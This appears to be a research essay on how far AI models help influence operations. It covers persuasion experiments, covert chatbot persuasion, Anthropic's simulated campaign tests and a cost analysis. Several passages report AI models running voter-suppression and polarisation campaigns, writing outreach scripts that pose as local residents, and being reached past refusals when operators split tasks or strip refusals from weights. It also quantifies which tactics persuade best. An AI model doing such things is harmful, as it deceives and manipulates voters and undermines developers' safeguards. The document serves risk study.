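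GPT-3 was therefore about as persuasive per reader as human propagandists, and its benefit to an operation was saved labour. Wack and colleagues found much the same when they tested DCWeekly's articles on American adults. The originals were also easy to match, since only 38.7 per cent of respondents found them trustworthy. The topics probably helped both kinds of article persuade readers. Josh Goldstein told Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that people may know little about foreign policy and may not have made up their minds about it, and that propaganda might do less to change which candidate they prefer. AI text can still change opinions on more familiar disputes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages from openly available models shifted opinions on several policies, including an assault weapons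 ban.

### Conversations

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an article can't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether this matters. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number at just over 42,000, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

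In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people by roughly nine points out of 100. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, but Hackenburg and colleagues' result is more convincing because their sample was far larger.

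Votes are harder to move than opinions on policy. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Brewminate reported a shift of about ten points in Canada and Poland. A small experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts found a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points. One possible reason for the larger effect there is that most Americans had probably thought little about psychedelics, whereas they had been hearing about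 Trump for a decade.

Even 2 to 3 points is a lot for a presidential race. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, although that figure comes from different studies with different measures. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video in one experiment. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words across seven turns, so some of their advantage may come from people spending longer on the argument.

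### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study is especially useful for estimating uplift because it varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person being persuaded. The table gives the gain from each change, in points out of 100.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training, across all models | 1.6 |
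| The same, among open models with identical later training | 1.8 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
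| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

Computing power is a proxy for model size here, since larger models usually take more of it to train. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference in persuasion between them comes from how OpenAI trained the model after the initial phase. The researchers would expect a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. Grok-3 was probably the largest model in the study, yet it persuaded people less than the newer GPT-4o did.

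Personalisation did little to make the models more persuasive, despite the worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal that campaigns could use personal data to tailor propaganda to each voter. The researchers gave models a person's stated reasons for their view, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well. No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than a point. This evidence suggests that an operation that steals a database of voters' details would gain more by using it to reach them than to tailor its arguments.

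Models persuaded people most when they made many checkable claims. Telling models to use facts worked better than telling them to use methods that psychologists recommend, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. But this may not work for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, with no reliable gain across the four models in that experiment. An operator would have to test prompts on real people to know which one to use.

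Combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate, but the inaccuracies don't seem to be the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

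### A small open-weight model against a frontier model

The result most relevant to uplift is for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the small models that CopyCop probably used. On its own, it shifted people's views by about 6 points. With help selecting its replies, it shifted them by about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that even actors with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

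That conclusion needs some qualification, because the small model relied on a frontier model to choose its replies. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies. A reward model predicted how much each would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion. An operation could probably train an open-weight model to score the replies instead, but it would still need tens of thousands of conversations with people who were willing to report their opinions before and after. A state could pay for that, though a small influence-for-hire firm might struggle to.

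The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also still ahead, at 11.8 points. Velez and colleagues made a more recent comparison in a test before their main experiment. A conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, moved them by 0.82. Taken at face value, these estimates make Claude about 45 per cent more persuasive, but each could be off by about 0.2 either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

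In the decomposition, that would multiply the persuasion term by 1.45 and leave the others alone:

marginal uplift = effect with the open-weight model × (1.45 − 1)

An operation that changed 1,000 minds with DeepSeek would change 1,450 with Claude. That gain would matter to an operation that already had thousands of people to talk to, but would make almost no difference to one whose videos get four views.

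General ability is also a poor predictor of which model will persuade best. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a hard test of expert knowledge, but in Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment it was no more persuasive overall than GPT-4.1, an older and less capable model. Claude models were the most persuasive in their experiments. The gaps in persuasiveness between commercial models are about as large as some of the gaps between commercial and open models, so it is hard to attribute a persuasive advantage to being at the frontier.

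Refusals might push operators towards open-weight models anyway, but whether a model refuses depends on the request. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, the chatbots never refused to argue the assigned side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Several frontier models raised belief substantially, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. An operation arguing about the minimum wage can therefore use a hosted model, while one spreading the claim that America invented AIDS might need an open-weight model.

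### Against debaters and canvassers

States already employ people to argue online, so an operation's best alternative to a chatbot may be a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled human. Participants typically spent 14 minutes discussing one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

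| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a contest among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Frontier AI models | about 13 |

The debaters were well placed to win. There were 56 of them, including four world champions, and they chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their slight improvement was not statistically significant.

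Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters.

This matters for influence operations because many of them use accounts that pretend to be human. An account that answers a political argument with 300 words in under a second reveals that it is automated, and participants rated the slower AI as more human-like. A covert operation may therefore have to slow its AI's replies and lose the advantage over champion debaters. Few troll farms employ champion debaters, however. If their staff are about as persuasive as the random online workers, an AI writing at human speed would still be about twice as persuasive as the staff, and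 it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

AI also did better at getting people to act. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and may not predict whether someone would change their vote or join a protest.

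These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers surveyed participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading would matter little to an operation timed for the week of an election, but one trying to turn a population against an alliance over several years would have to keep talking to the same people.

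### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot in people's daily lives instead of in a survey. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first kept the ordinary assistant. The second got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

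The hidden instructions moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was not statistically different from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, the hidden instructions had a barely statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

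The two groups differed in much more than whether the persuasion was hidden. Many people in the covert group never encountered any persuasion. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of their conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page of everyone's assistant. Even then, only 60 per cent of the covert group ever saw a mention.

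Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people whom the argument reached, which is double the overall figure but about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert argument was also much weaker. The assistant was told to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and the relevant passages had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

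Timing favoured the open conversation too. The researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before that survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This is only a rough guide to how much the effect fades, because these people may have differed from the others. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how much of the 21 points lasted.

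A smaller test during the first four weeks suggests that secrecy itself isn't the main obstacle, since hidden persuasion worked better when people were discussing the subject. The researchers paid everyone in the test to discuss social media with the assistant, and gave half of them a version with hidden instructions to be positive about social media. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the main covert effect, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later.

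Repetition didn't make the persuasion much more effective. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, and people whose earlier chats suggested more chances to raise the argument weren't more persuaded, although they received more than twice as many persuasive conversations. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it.

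### From the laboratory to a campaign

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon, chatbots in that study were cheaper per voter persuaded than ordinary campaigning with the cost of reaching people included, but by about half at most. Experiments that pay people to listen measure only the second step. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that such experiments ignore whether people consider this kind of outreach legitimate, which could affect whether they reply.

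People's attention is hard to get, even with payment. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Many probably never opened the email, and signing up for a three-month study is a bigger commitment than answering a message. If a covert persona contacted ten million strangers and one in a thousand argued with it at length, an effect of 21 percentage points would change the minds of about 2,100 of those 10,000 people. If the effect faded as much as it did in the 2026 follow-up, only about 300 would still think differently several months later. The operation would also need enough accounts to send ten million unsolicited messages without the platforms noticing.

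The people who did reply might be hard to persuade. People who seek out political arguments tend to have firm opinions, as the strong Republicans in the Internet Research Agency's audience did. In an experiment, random assignment means that undecided and uninterested people see the arguments too.

Most of these studies also leave out opposing messages. Outside the studies, a voter who hears one side from a chatbot will probably hear the other from friends, advertisements or another chatbot. The videos from Chinese state television had a much smaller effect on people who also watched American ones, and Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of the AI's promotion of a conspiracy theory. In a live campaign, opponents can correct inaccurate claims. Participants in the 2026 study could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, so someone else would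 usually have to make the correction.

Persuasion also depends on what people think of the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. An operation that hides its origins can avoid this effect until someone exposes it.

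Sowing doubt may be easier than winning votes. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the AI tried to reinforce those views. If that holds elsewhere, AI would be more useful to a state for spreading doubt than for energising its supporters. The evidence is mixed, though, because Lin and colleagues found that support strengthened slightly among voters who already favoured the chatbot's candidate.

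Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuades people better than experts do, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be getting results with it, and that there is no evidence they are. The argument has some force, since the models have been widely available. But private conversations leave few public traces, and even the best study of the 2016 trolls could have missed a modest effect on attitudes. Legitimate campaigns may soon produce better evidence. Some were experimenting with AI text messages to voters before the 2026 American midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

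### Could an operation get people to listen?

The strongest objection to the argument above is that an operation needn't approach strangers with a political message. A persona can spend months in a hobby group, a diaspora forum or a dating app before it mentions politics, and a language model can keep up hundreds of such relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human and AI persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The exiled Iranian opposition network that had Claude imitate a real activist avoided the months of preparation by using relationships the activist had already built.

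No randomised study has tested a persona of this kind, partly because deceiving people for months would be hard to justify ethically. Velez and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that familiarity is enough, since their participants had used the assistant for a month and those who trusted it more were not significantly more persuaded. But an assistant that slips in a sentence about basic income is very different from a friend who wants to talk about the war. A persona that could turn a relationship into a real political conversation might have an effect closer to that of the open conversation, at least for a while. It would probably suit operations against small groups, such as exiles or officials' staff, better than attempts to swing an election.

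Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a widely used chatbot every week, and a state that controlled its maker could change its instructions for all of them at once. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed quickly. The basic income experiment is the best available test of a subtler attempt to sway users, and it suggests a small effect on any one issue. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of that size could matter in a close election.

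People also seldom raise political subjects with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude conversations in the United States in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A chatbot's maker could give it a general political slant instead of targeting a single issue. The slant could then affect many more conversations, but outside auditors would also have many more chances to detect it.

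The experiment may still understate what a determined government could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and deliberately kept them restrained. They did not train the model to persuade, although such training raised the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, and they did not alter the sources it searched. A foreign state can try to influence those sources without controlling a chatbot or having its weights, by publishing material for chatbots to find and repeat to users who ask about the subject.

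## What capability tests and simulations show

A persuasion experiment starts with someone who is already reading or chatting. To reach that person, an influence operation has to open accounts, make them believable, post at plausible hours and replace the accounts that platforms ban. GoLaxy apparently hadn't managed to automate this work with DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic tests whether newer models can do it by putting them in charge of a campaign on a simulated social network.

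### Anthropic's campaign test

Anthropic introduced the test in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The model gets tools for using simulated social media platforms, which moderate its posts and present other obstacles. In the first scenario, a user tells it to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through fake grassroots activity. In the second, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. The score for each scenario is the share of 70 criteria that the model meets. The criteria include posting at realistic times for an account's stated location and adjusting content in response to engagement data.

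Anthropic runs the test on "helpful-only" models, which have less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure ability rather than willingness. The fully trained models scored close to zero because they generally refused at the start.

In July 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rebuilt the test to make it more realistic. Models now have to find phone numbers and email addresses before they can create accounts, they can read replies to their posts, and the operator may change the campaign's aim halfway through. The new scores are out of 32, and each is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level. In the later releases that used the old test, scores were averages of nine runs across three levels of platform resistance, so the old and new scores aren't comparable.

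| Helpful-only model | First version, voter suppression | First version, polarisation | Rebuilt version, voter suppression (of 32) | Rebuilt version, polarisation (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.0 | 24.0 |
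| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 29.5 | 28.5 |

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks in the first round of testing. This is true only of their averages across the two scenarios, which were 50.8 and 52.0 per cent respectively. Mythos Preview met fewer than half the criteria in the polarisation scenario, and Opus 4.6 met more than half in the voter suppression scenario.

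Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still needed a person to direct most steps of an influence operation. The model couldn't manage personas and networks of accounts effectively by itself, or coordinate the delivery of content. Outside evaluators' results were consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

The next big improvement came with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model attributes the gain mostly to better handling of obstacles such as suspended accounts, and reports a negligible difference in the quality of the content. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 then did worse than Opus 4.8 because its accounts' activity was easier to detect in the voter suppression scenario and because, in the polarisation scenario, it struggled to keep its accounts coordinated once the platforms had flagged them.

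Mythos 5.1 scored almost full marks in a simulated influence campaign in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model associates scores in this range with running deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. But the company called the result inconclusive because the score was near the test's maximum and Claude had played the campaign's targets.

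### The advantage of a stronger model

The score gaps between successive models give a rough idea of how much a more capable model adds to this kind of work. Mythos Preview scored 5.1 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 in the voter suppression scenario and 8.4 points higher in the polarisation scenario (about four and six of the 70 criteria). Seven weeks later, Opus 4.8 scored 13.8 and 13.0 points higher than Mythos Preview (about ten and nine criteria). On the rebuilt test, Mythos 5.1 scored 8.5 and 4.5 marks out of 32 higher than Opus 4.8, a model three months older.

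Uplift depends on how much better a frontier model is than an open-weight model, but Anthropic's tables contain only Claude models. If the best open-weight model were about as good at running campaigns as Opus 4.8, the frontier model's advantage on this test would be those 8.5 and 4.5 marks. If it were closer to Sonnet 5, the advantage would be 11.0 and 6.5 marks. Running an open-weight model through the same test would measure the advantage directly, and would be much easier than a study with human participants.

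Small gaps in the table don't mean much, because Anthropic gives no margins of error and each score depends on only a handful of runs. Opus 4.8 was 6.2 points ahead of Mythos 5 in the original voter suppression scenario but three points behind it in the rebuilt one. General ability doesn't reliably predict these scores either, since Opus 4.8 easily beat Mythos Preview despite being the weaker model overall. The helpful-only models had less training to refuse but may still have had some, so a remaining tendency to refuse could also explain some of the differences.

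The largest gap is between models with and without safety training. In Anthropic's tests of the voter suppression scenario, Mythos Preview scored near zero with safety training and 59.5 per cent in its helpful-only version. Taken at face value, this means that someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would gain far more than someone who switched to a newer model.

But an operator with hosted access wouldn't normally ask Claude to run an entire voter suppression campaign. The operators in the takedown reports asked for a script, a translation or a status report, and often got it. Anthropic also tests models in simulated conversations that copy the step-by-step approach of real operators. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in these 90 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 94 per cent of the time. In one trial conversation, Mythos 5 wrote voter outreach scripts that appeared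 to come from members of the local community, although its reasoning included the point that this could be deceptive. Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up.

An operator who divides up the work would therefore get more from the model than the near-zero score implies, but might be banned. The operator could also use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. This test doesn't measure how much better a stolen model would be than either option.

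### A checklist score is not a change in opinion

The campaign scores and the persuasion effects are both percentages, but they aren't comparable. A model that meets 5 per cent more of the criteria has done three or four more things that a competent operator would do. The score doesn't measure whether any voters changed their minds.

The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi would probably have met many such criteria, yet almost nobody watched its videos. The criteria also differ in importance. Posting at the wrong hour may not matter, but losing every account on the second day ends the campaign. Both failures can lower a count of completed criteria by the same amount.

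In a Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation published in March 2026, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The model they tested used manipulative tactics when they told it to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used those tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Results also differed by topic and country.

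If counting tactics is a poor guide to success in a single conversation, it is probably a worse guide across a campaign, where most of the intended audience may never see the message. Google DeepMind's experiments also can't show whether a model could find those people and keep its accounts running long enough to talk to them.

### Small models that stay in character

One task in Anthropic's test is to keep up a set of personas, which small models may already do well. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models that can run on consumer hardware: versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the Gemini model built into Google's Chrome browser. Each played eight personas, such as a sarcastic, aggressive far-right man or woman and an empathetic moderate, in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people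 invite others to argue with them.

The models wrote 11,520 replies. Half answered the original post, and half answered the comment that the post's author had picked as the most convincing. Another copy of Qwen rated each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance. The average of these three ratings was the reply's "persona fidelity".

The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did. The personas also became more ideological, and more often extreme, when they answered a counter-argument. Olejnik concluded that even individuals could now automate propaganda production, and that defenders should concentrate on detecting coordinated accounts instead of restricting access to models. The personas' consistency might make them easier to detect, since real people vary more from one conversation to the next.

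The evidence supports the claim about writing better than the one about whole operations. Each persona wrote single replies of about 300 characters, and never had to keep track of earlier arguments over several weeks or open a new account after a ban. No human judged whether the replies were convincing, and Qwen rated its own replies as well as those of the other models. Still, the result fits with what Anthropic found for Opus 4.8. If a model that runs on a good home computer can already write in character, a frontier model's advantage has to come mainly from managing the campaign.

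### A campaign on 10,000 simulated people

Anthropic's test measures what the operator does. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, tried to simulate the audience's response as well. They built a social network with 10,000 simulated civilians, each with a persona and a place in the follower graph, and ran it with and without 1,000 AI operators. The operators worked through ten phases, from studying the population to amplifying their message and adapting it. A hidden manager gave them instructions but couldn't post.

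When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and a formula changed the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × individual weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

The measure of the campaign's effect is the extra movement towards its goal compared with a matching run that had no operators:

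lift = change with operators − change without operators

Over 13 pairs of runs, the campaign raised average trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant but small, equivalent to 1.3 to 3.4 points out of 100.

Statistical significance here means only that the difference was larger than the random variation between runs of the program, so it is no evidence that real people would respond the same way. Olejnik and colleagues chose the update rate themselves, and doubling it would have doubled how far each exposure moved opinions. They state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

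The simulated campaign was also very large relative to its audience. It had one operator for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator. By comparison, the Internet Research Agency had about one Twitter account for every 7,500 Americans whose feeds included its posts.

In IO Factory's simulation, the campaigns on Russia and on insects moved opinion by almost the same amount, but the civilians wrote about three times as many posts about Russia. An analyst who judged the campaigns by the number of posts would have ranked them wrongly.

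The experiment doesn't measure marginal uplift because it compares an AI campaign with no campaign. The researchers could come closer to measuring it by running the same campaign with operators based on different models, while keeping the civilians and the judge the same. In the main runs, one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, did every job that required a language model.

### What simulated people can and cannot establish

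Simulations are useful for finding where a model fails. A model that can't keep its accounts coordinated against simulated moderators will probably struggle against real ones too, although better supporting software might fix the problem. Success is harder to interpret because the simulated platform may be easier to fool than a real one. Mythos 5's difficulties with flagged accounts are therefore more informative than Mythos 5.1's near-perfect scores.

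Researchers can also repeat a simulated campaign many times and change one thing each time, which is impossible with a real one. They can use the recorded activity to test detection tools without exposing anyone to propaganda.

Simulations can't measure how much real people's opinions would change. A simulated user processes whatever post the program selects, while a real user may scroll past it. When the same model, or a close relative, writes the posts and plays the audience, the two may share preferences that real readers don't. Simulations also can't predict whether someone like Elon Musk will repost a fake video. Anthropic acknowledges that only human participants can show whether someone comes to trust a persona, or whether a change in belief persists.

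A simulation would be more useful if researchers checked it against a known result. For example, they could simulate the eight-week basic income experiment without giving the program any of the findings. If the simulated users shifted by 20 points when real users hardly shifted at all, the program would not be reliable enough to forecast a campaign. Even a good match would only justify trusting it in similar settings.

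### The missing experiment

None of these tests shows how much better a team of people would do with a frontier model than with the best alternative tool. Researchers could measure this with a randomised uplift trial, in which teams of equal skill get different tools and each runs a campaign on a closed platform with real, consenting users. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its sources of evidence on catastrophic risks, but its influence test involves no human teams.

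Each team might have three people with experience in marketing, political campaigning or online communities. After a short skills test, the researchers would group similar teams and randomly assign the teams in each group to different tools. Every team would have the same goal, budget and training time, and would get two weeks to work.

| Arm | Tools | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
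| No generative AI | Search, older translation software, templates, scheduling tools | The starting point |
| Open-weight model | The best downloadable model, with refusals removed | What a free model adds to the tools above |
| Frontier model | A helpful-only frontier model with the same supporting software | What a frontier model adds to a free one |

A fourth arm could use the frontier model through ordinary hosted access, with refusals, monitoring and bans. The difference in results between the two frontier arms would estimate how much an operation gains from stolen weights. The open-weight team would need supporting software as good as the frontier team's, or the trial would partly measure software quality.

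Each team would work in its own community of about 100 users, who would also see ordinary posts and opposing views. Independent moderators who did not know which tools each team had would remove accounts that broke the rules. Some communities would have no campaign, to show how opinions change without one.

The main outcomes should be the number of posts, how many real users saw and engaged with them, the change in opinion per person reached, and how much of that change remained after a month. The researchers should also record staff hours, how many accounts survived, and whether users could identify the covert ones. Reporting only the number of posts would favour the AI teams even if nobody read their posts.

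The number of teams matters more than the number of users, because everyone in a community is exposed to the same team. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two arms, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the standard approximation is:

teams per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the arms divided by the typical spread of results between teams. For a d of 0.5, each arm needs about 63 teams, so three arms need 189 teams, 567 operators and 18,900 users, plus the communities without a campaign. If teams' results typically varied by 3 points out of 100, the trial could detect a difference of 1.5 points. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many teams.

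Opinion change may differ by less than 1.5 points between an open-weight and a frontier model. Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot probably moved opinions on basic income by less than a point out of 100. Engagement from real users would be a sensible main outcome for comparing the two models, with opinion change as a secondary outcome, because engagement may differ more. A pilot with 25 teams per arm could detect an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, which might be enough to compare AI with no AI.

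The trial would still underestimate some effects and exaggerate others. Paid users would be more attentive than ordinary ones, but knowing that covert accounts might be present would also make them more suspicious. A closed platform has no newspapers or celebrities to spread a story, and two weeks is too short to build a friendship that a patient operator might exploit. The results would be more reliable for comparing tools than for predicting votes.

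Consent is the main ethical requirement. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor. After this became public in 2025 and caused an outcry, they decided not to publish the study. Participants in an uplift trial would have to agree beforehand to encounter covert persuasion, be free to leave at any time, and get a full explanation and corrections at the end.

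The campaigns should concern an invented local dispute or a low-stakes policy, with no real candidates, voting information or attacks on ethnic or religious groups. Teams shouldn't contact anyone outside the platform. The helpful-only model should stay on its developer's computers, and an independent board should be able to stop a campaign that distresses people. The researchers should publish the size of the effects but withhold the prompts and tactics that worked best, because those would help real operators.

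## What AI saves an operation, and which costs remain

Until someone runs such a trial, we can compare tools by cost instead. Even if a language model is no more persuasive than a human writer, it can help an operation by saving money that the operators then spend on reaching more people. How much it saves depends on how much they were spending on writing before.

### The cost of a post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short social media posts. In the first, people write everything:

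cost per human post = w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. In the second, a language model drafts the posts and a person reviews them, throwing out the bad ones and lightly editing the rest:

cost per AI post = (w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p

α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, IC is the price of generating one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Dividing by p means that each usable post also carries the cost of the discarded drafts.

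| Parameter | Range used in 2023 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage (w) | $1.41–9.53 an hour | Job advertisements and news reports on Russian troll farms |
| Posts written per hour (L) | 5–25 | News reports on Russian troll farms |
| Reviewing speed (α) | 2–10 times writing speed | Studies of programmers using AI suggestions |
| Price per draft (IC) | $0.0006–0.024 | OpenAI's and Cohere's prices, plus a margin for operators who run their own model |
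| Cost of being banned (P) | 0.5–2 hours' wages | Assumption |

At the middle of these ranges, a person earning $5.47 an hour writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 36 cents. Reviewing a draft takes a sixth as long as writing a post, so each draft costs 6 cents to review, plus 1 cent for the model. If three in four drafts are usable, each finished post costs about 9 cents.

Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. A human-written post cost 44 cents on average, and AI became cheaper once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. With three-quarters usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saved about $3 million, or just over two-thirds of its writing costs. The 95 per cent interval for the savings runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because little is known about troll farms' wages and productivity. Ten million posts is also a large total, which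 only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded in the data that Twitter released on state-linked campaigns between 2018 and 2021. Russia had about 5 million.

These figures are from 2023, but changes in model prices hardly affect them. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per chatbot conversation in 2025, or roughly a cent per reply at the five replies typical of their experiments. At a cent per draft, the 10-million-post campaign saves $3.1 million. It would save $3.2 million if the model were free, and still $2.6 million if each draft cost 5 cents. The reviewer's time, at about 9 cents per draft, matters far more than the model's price.

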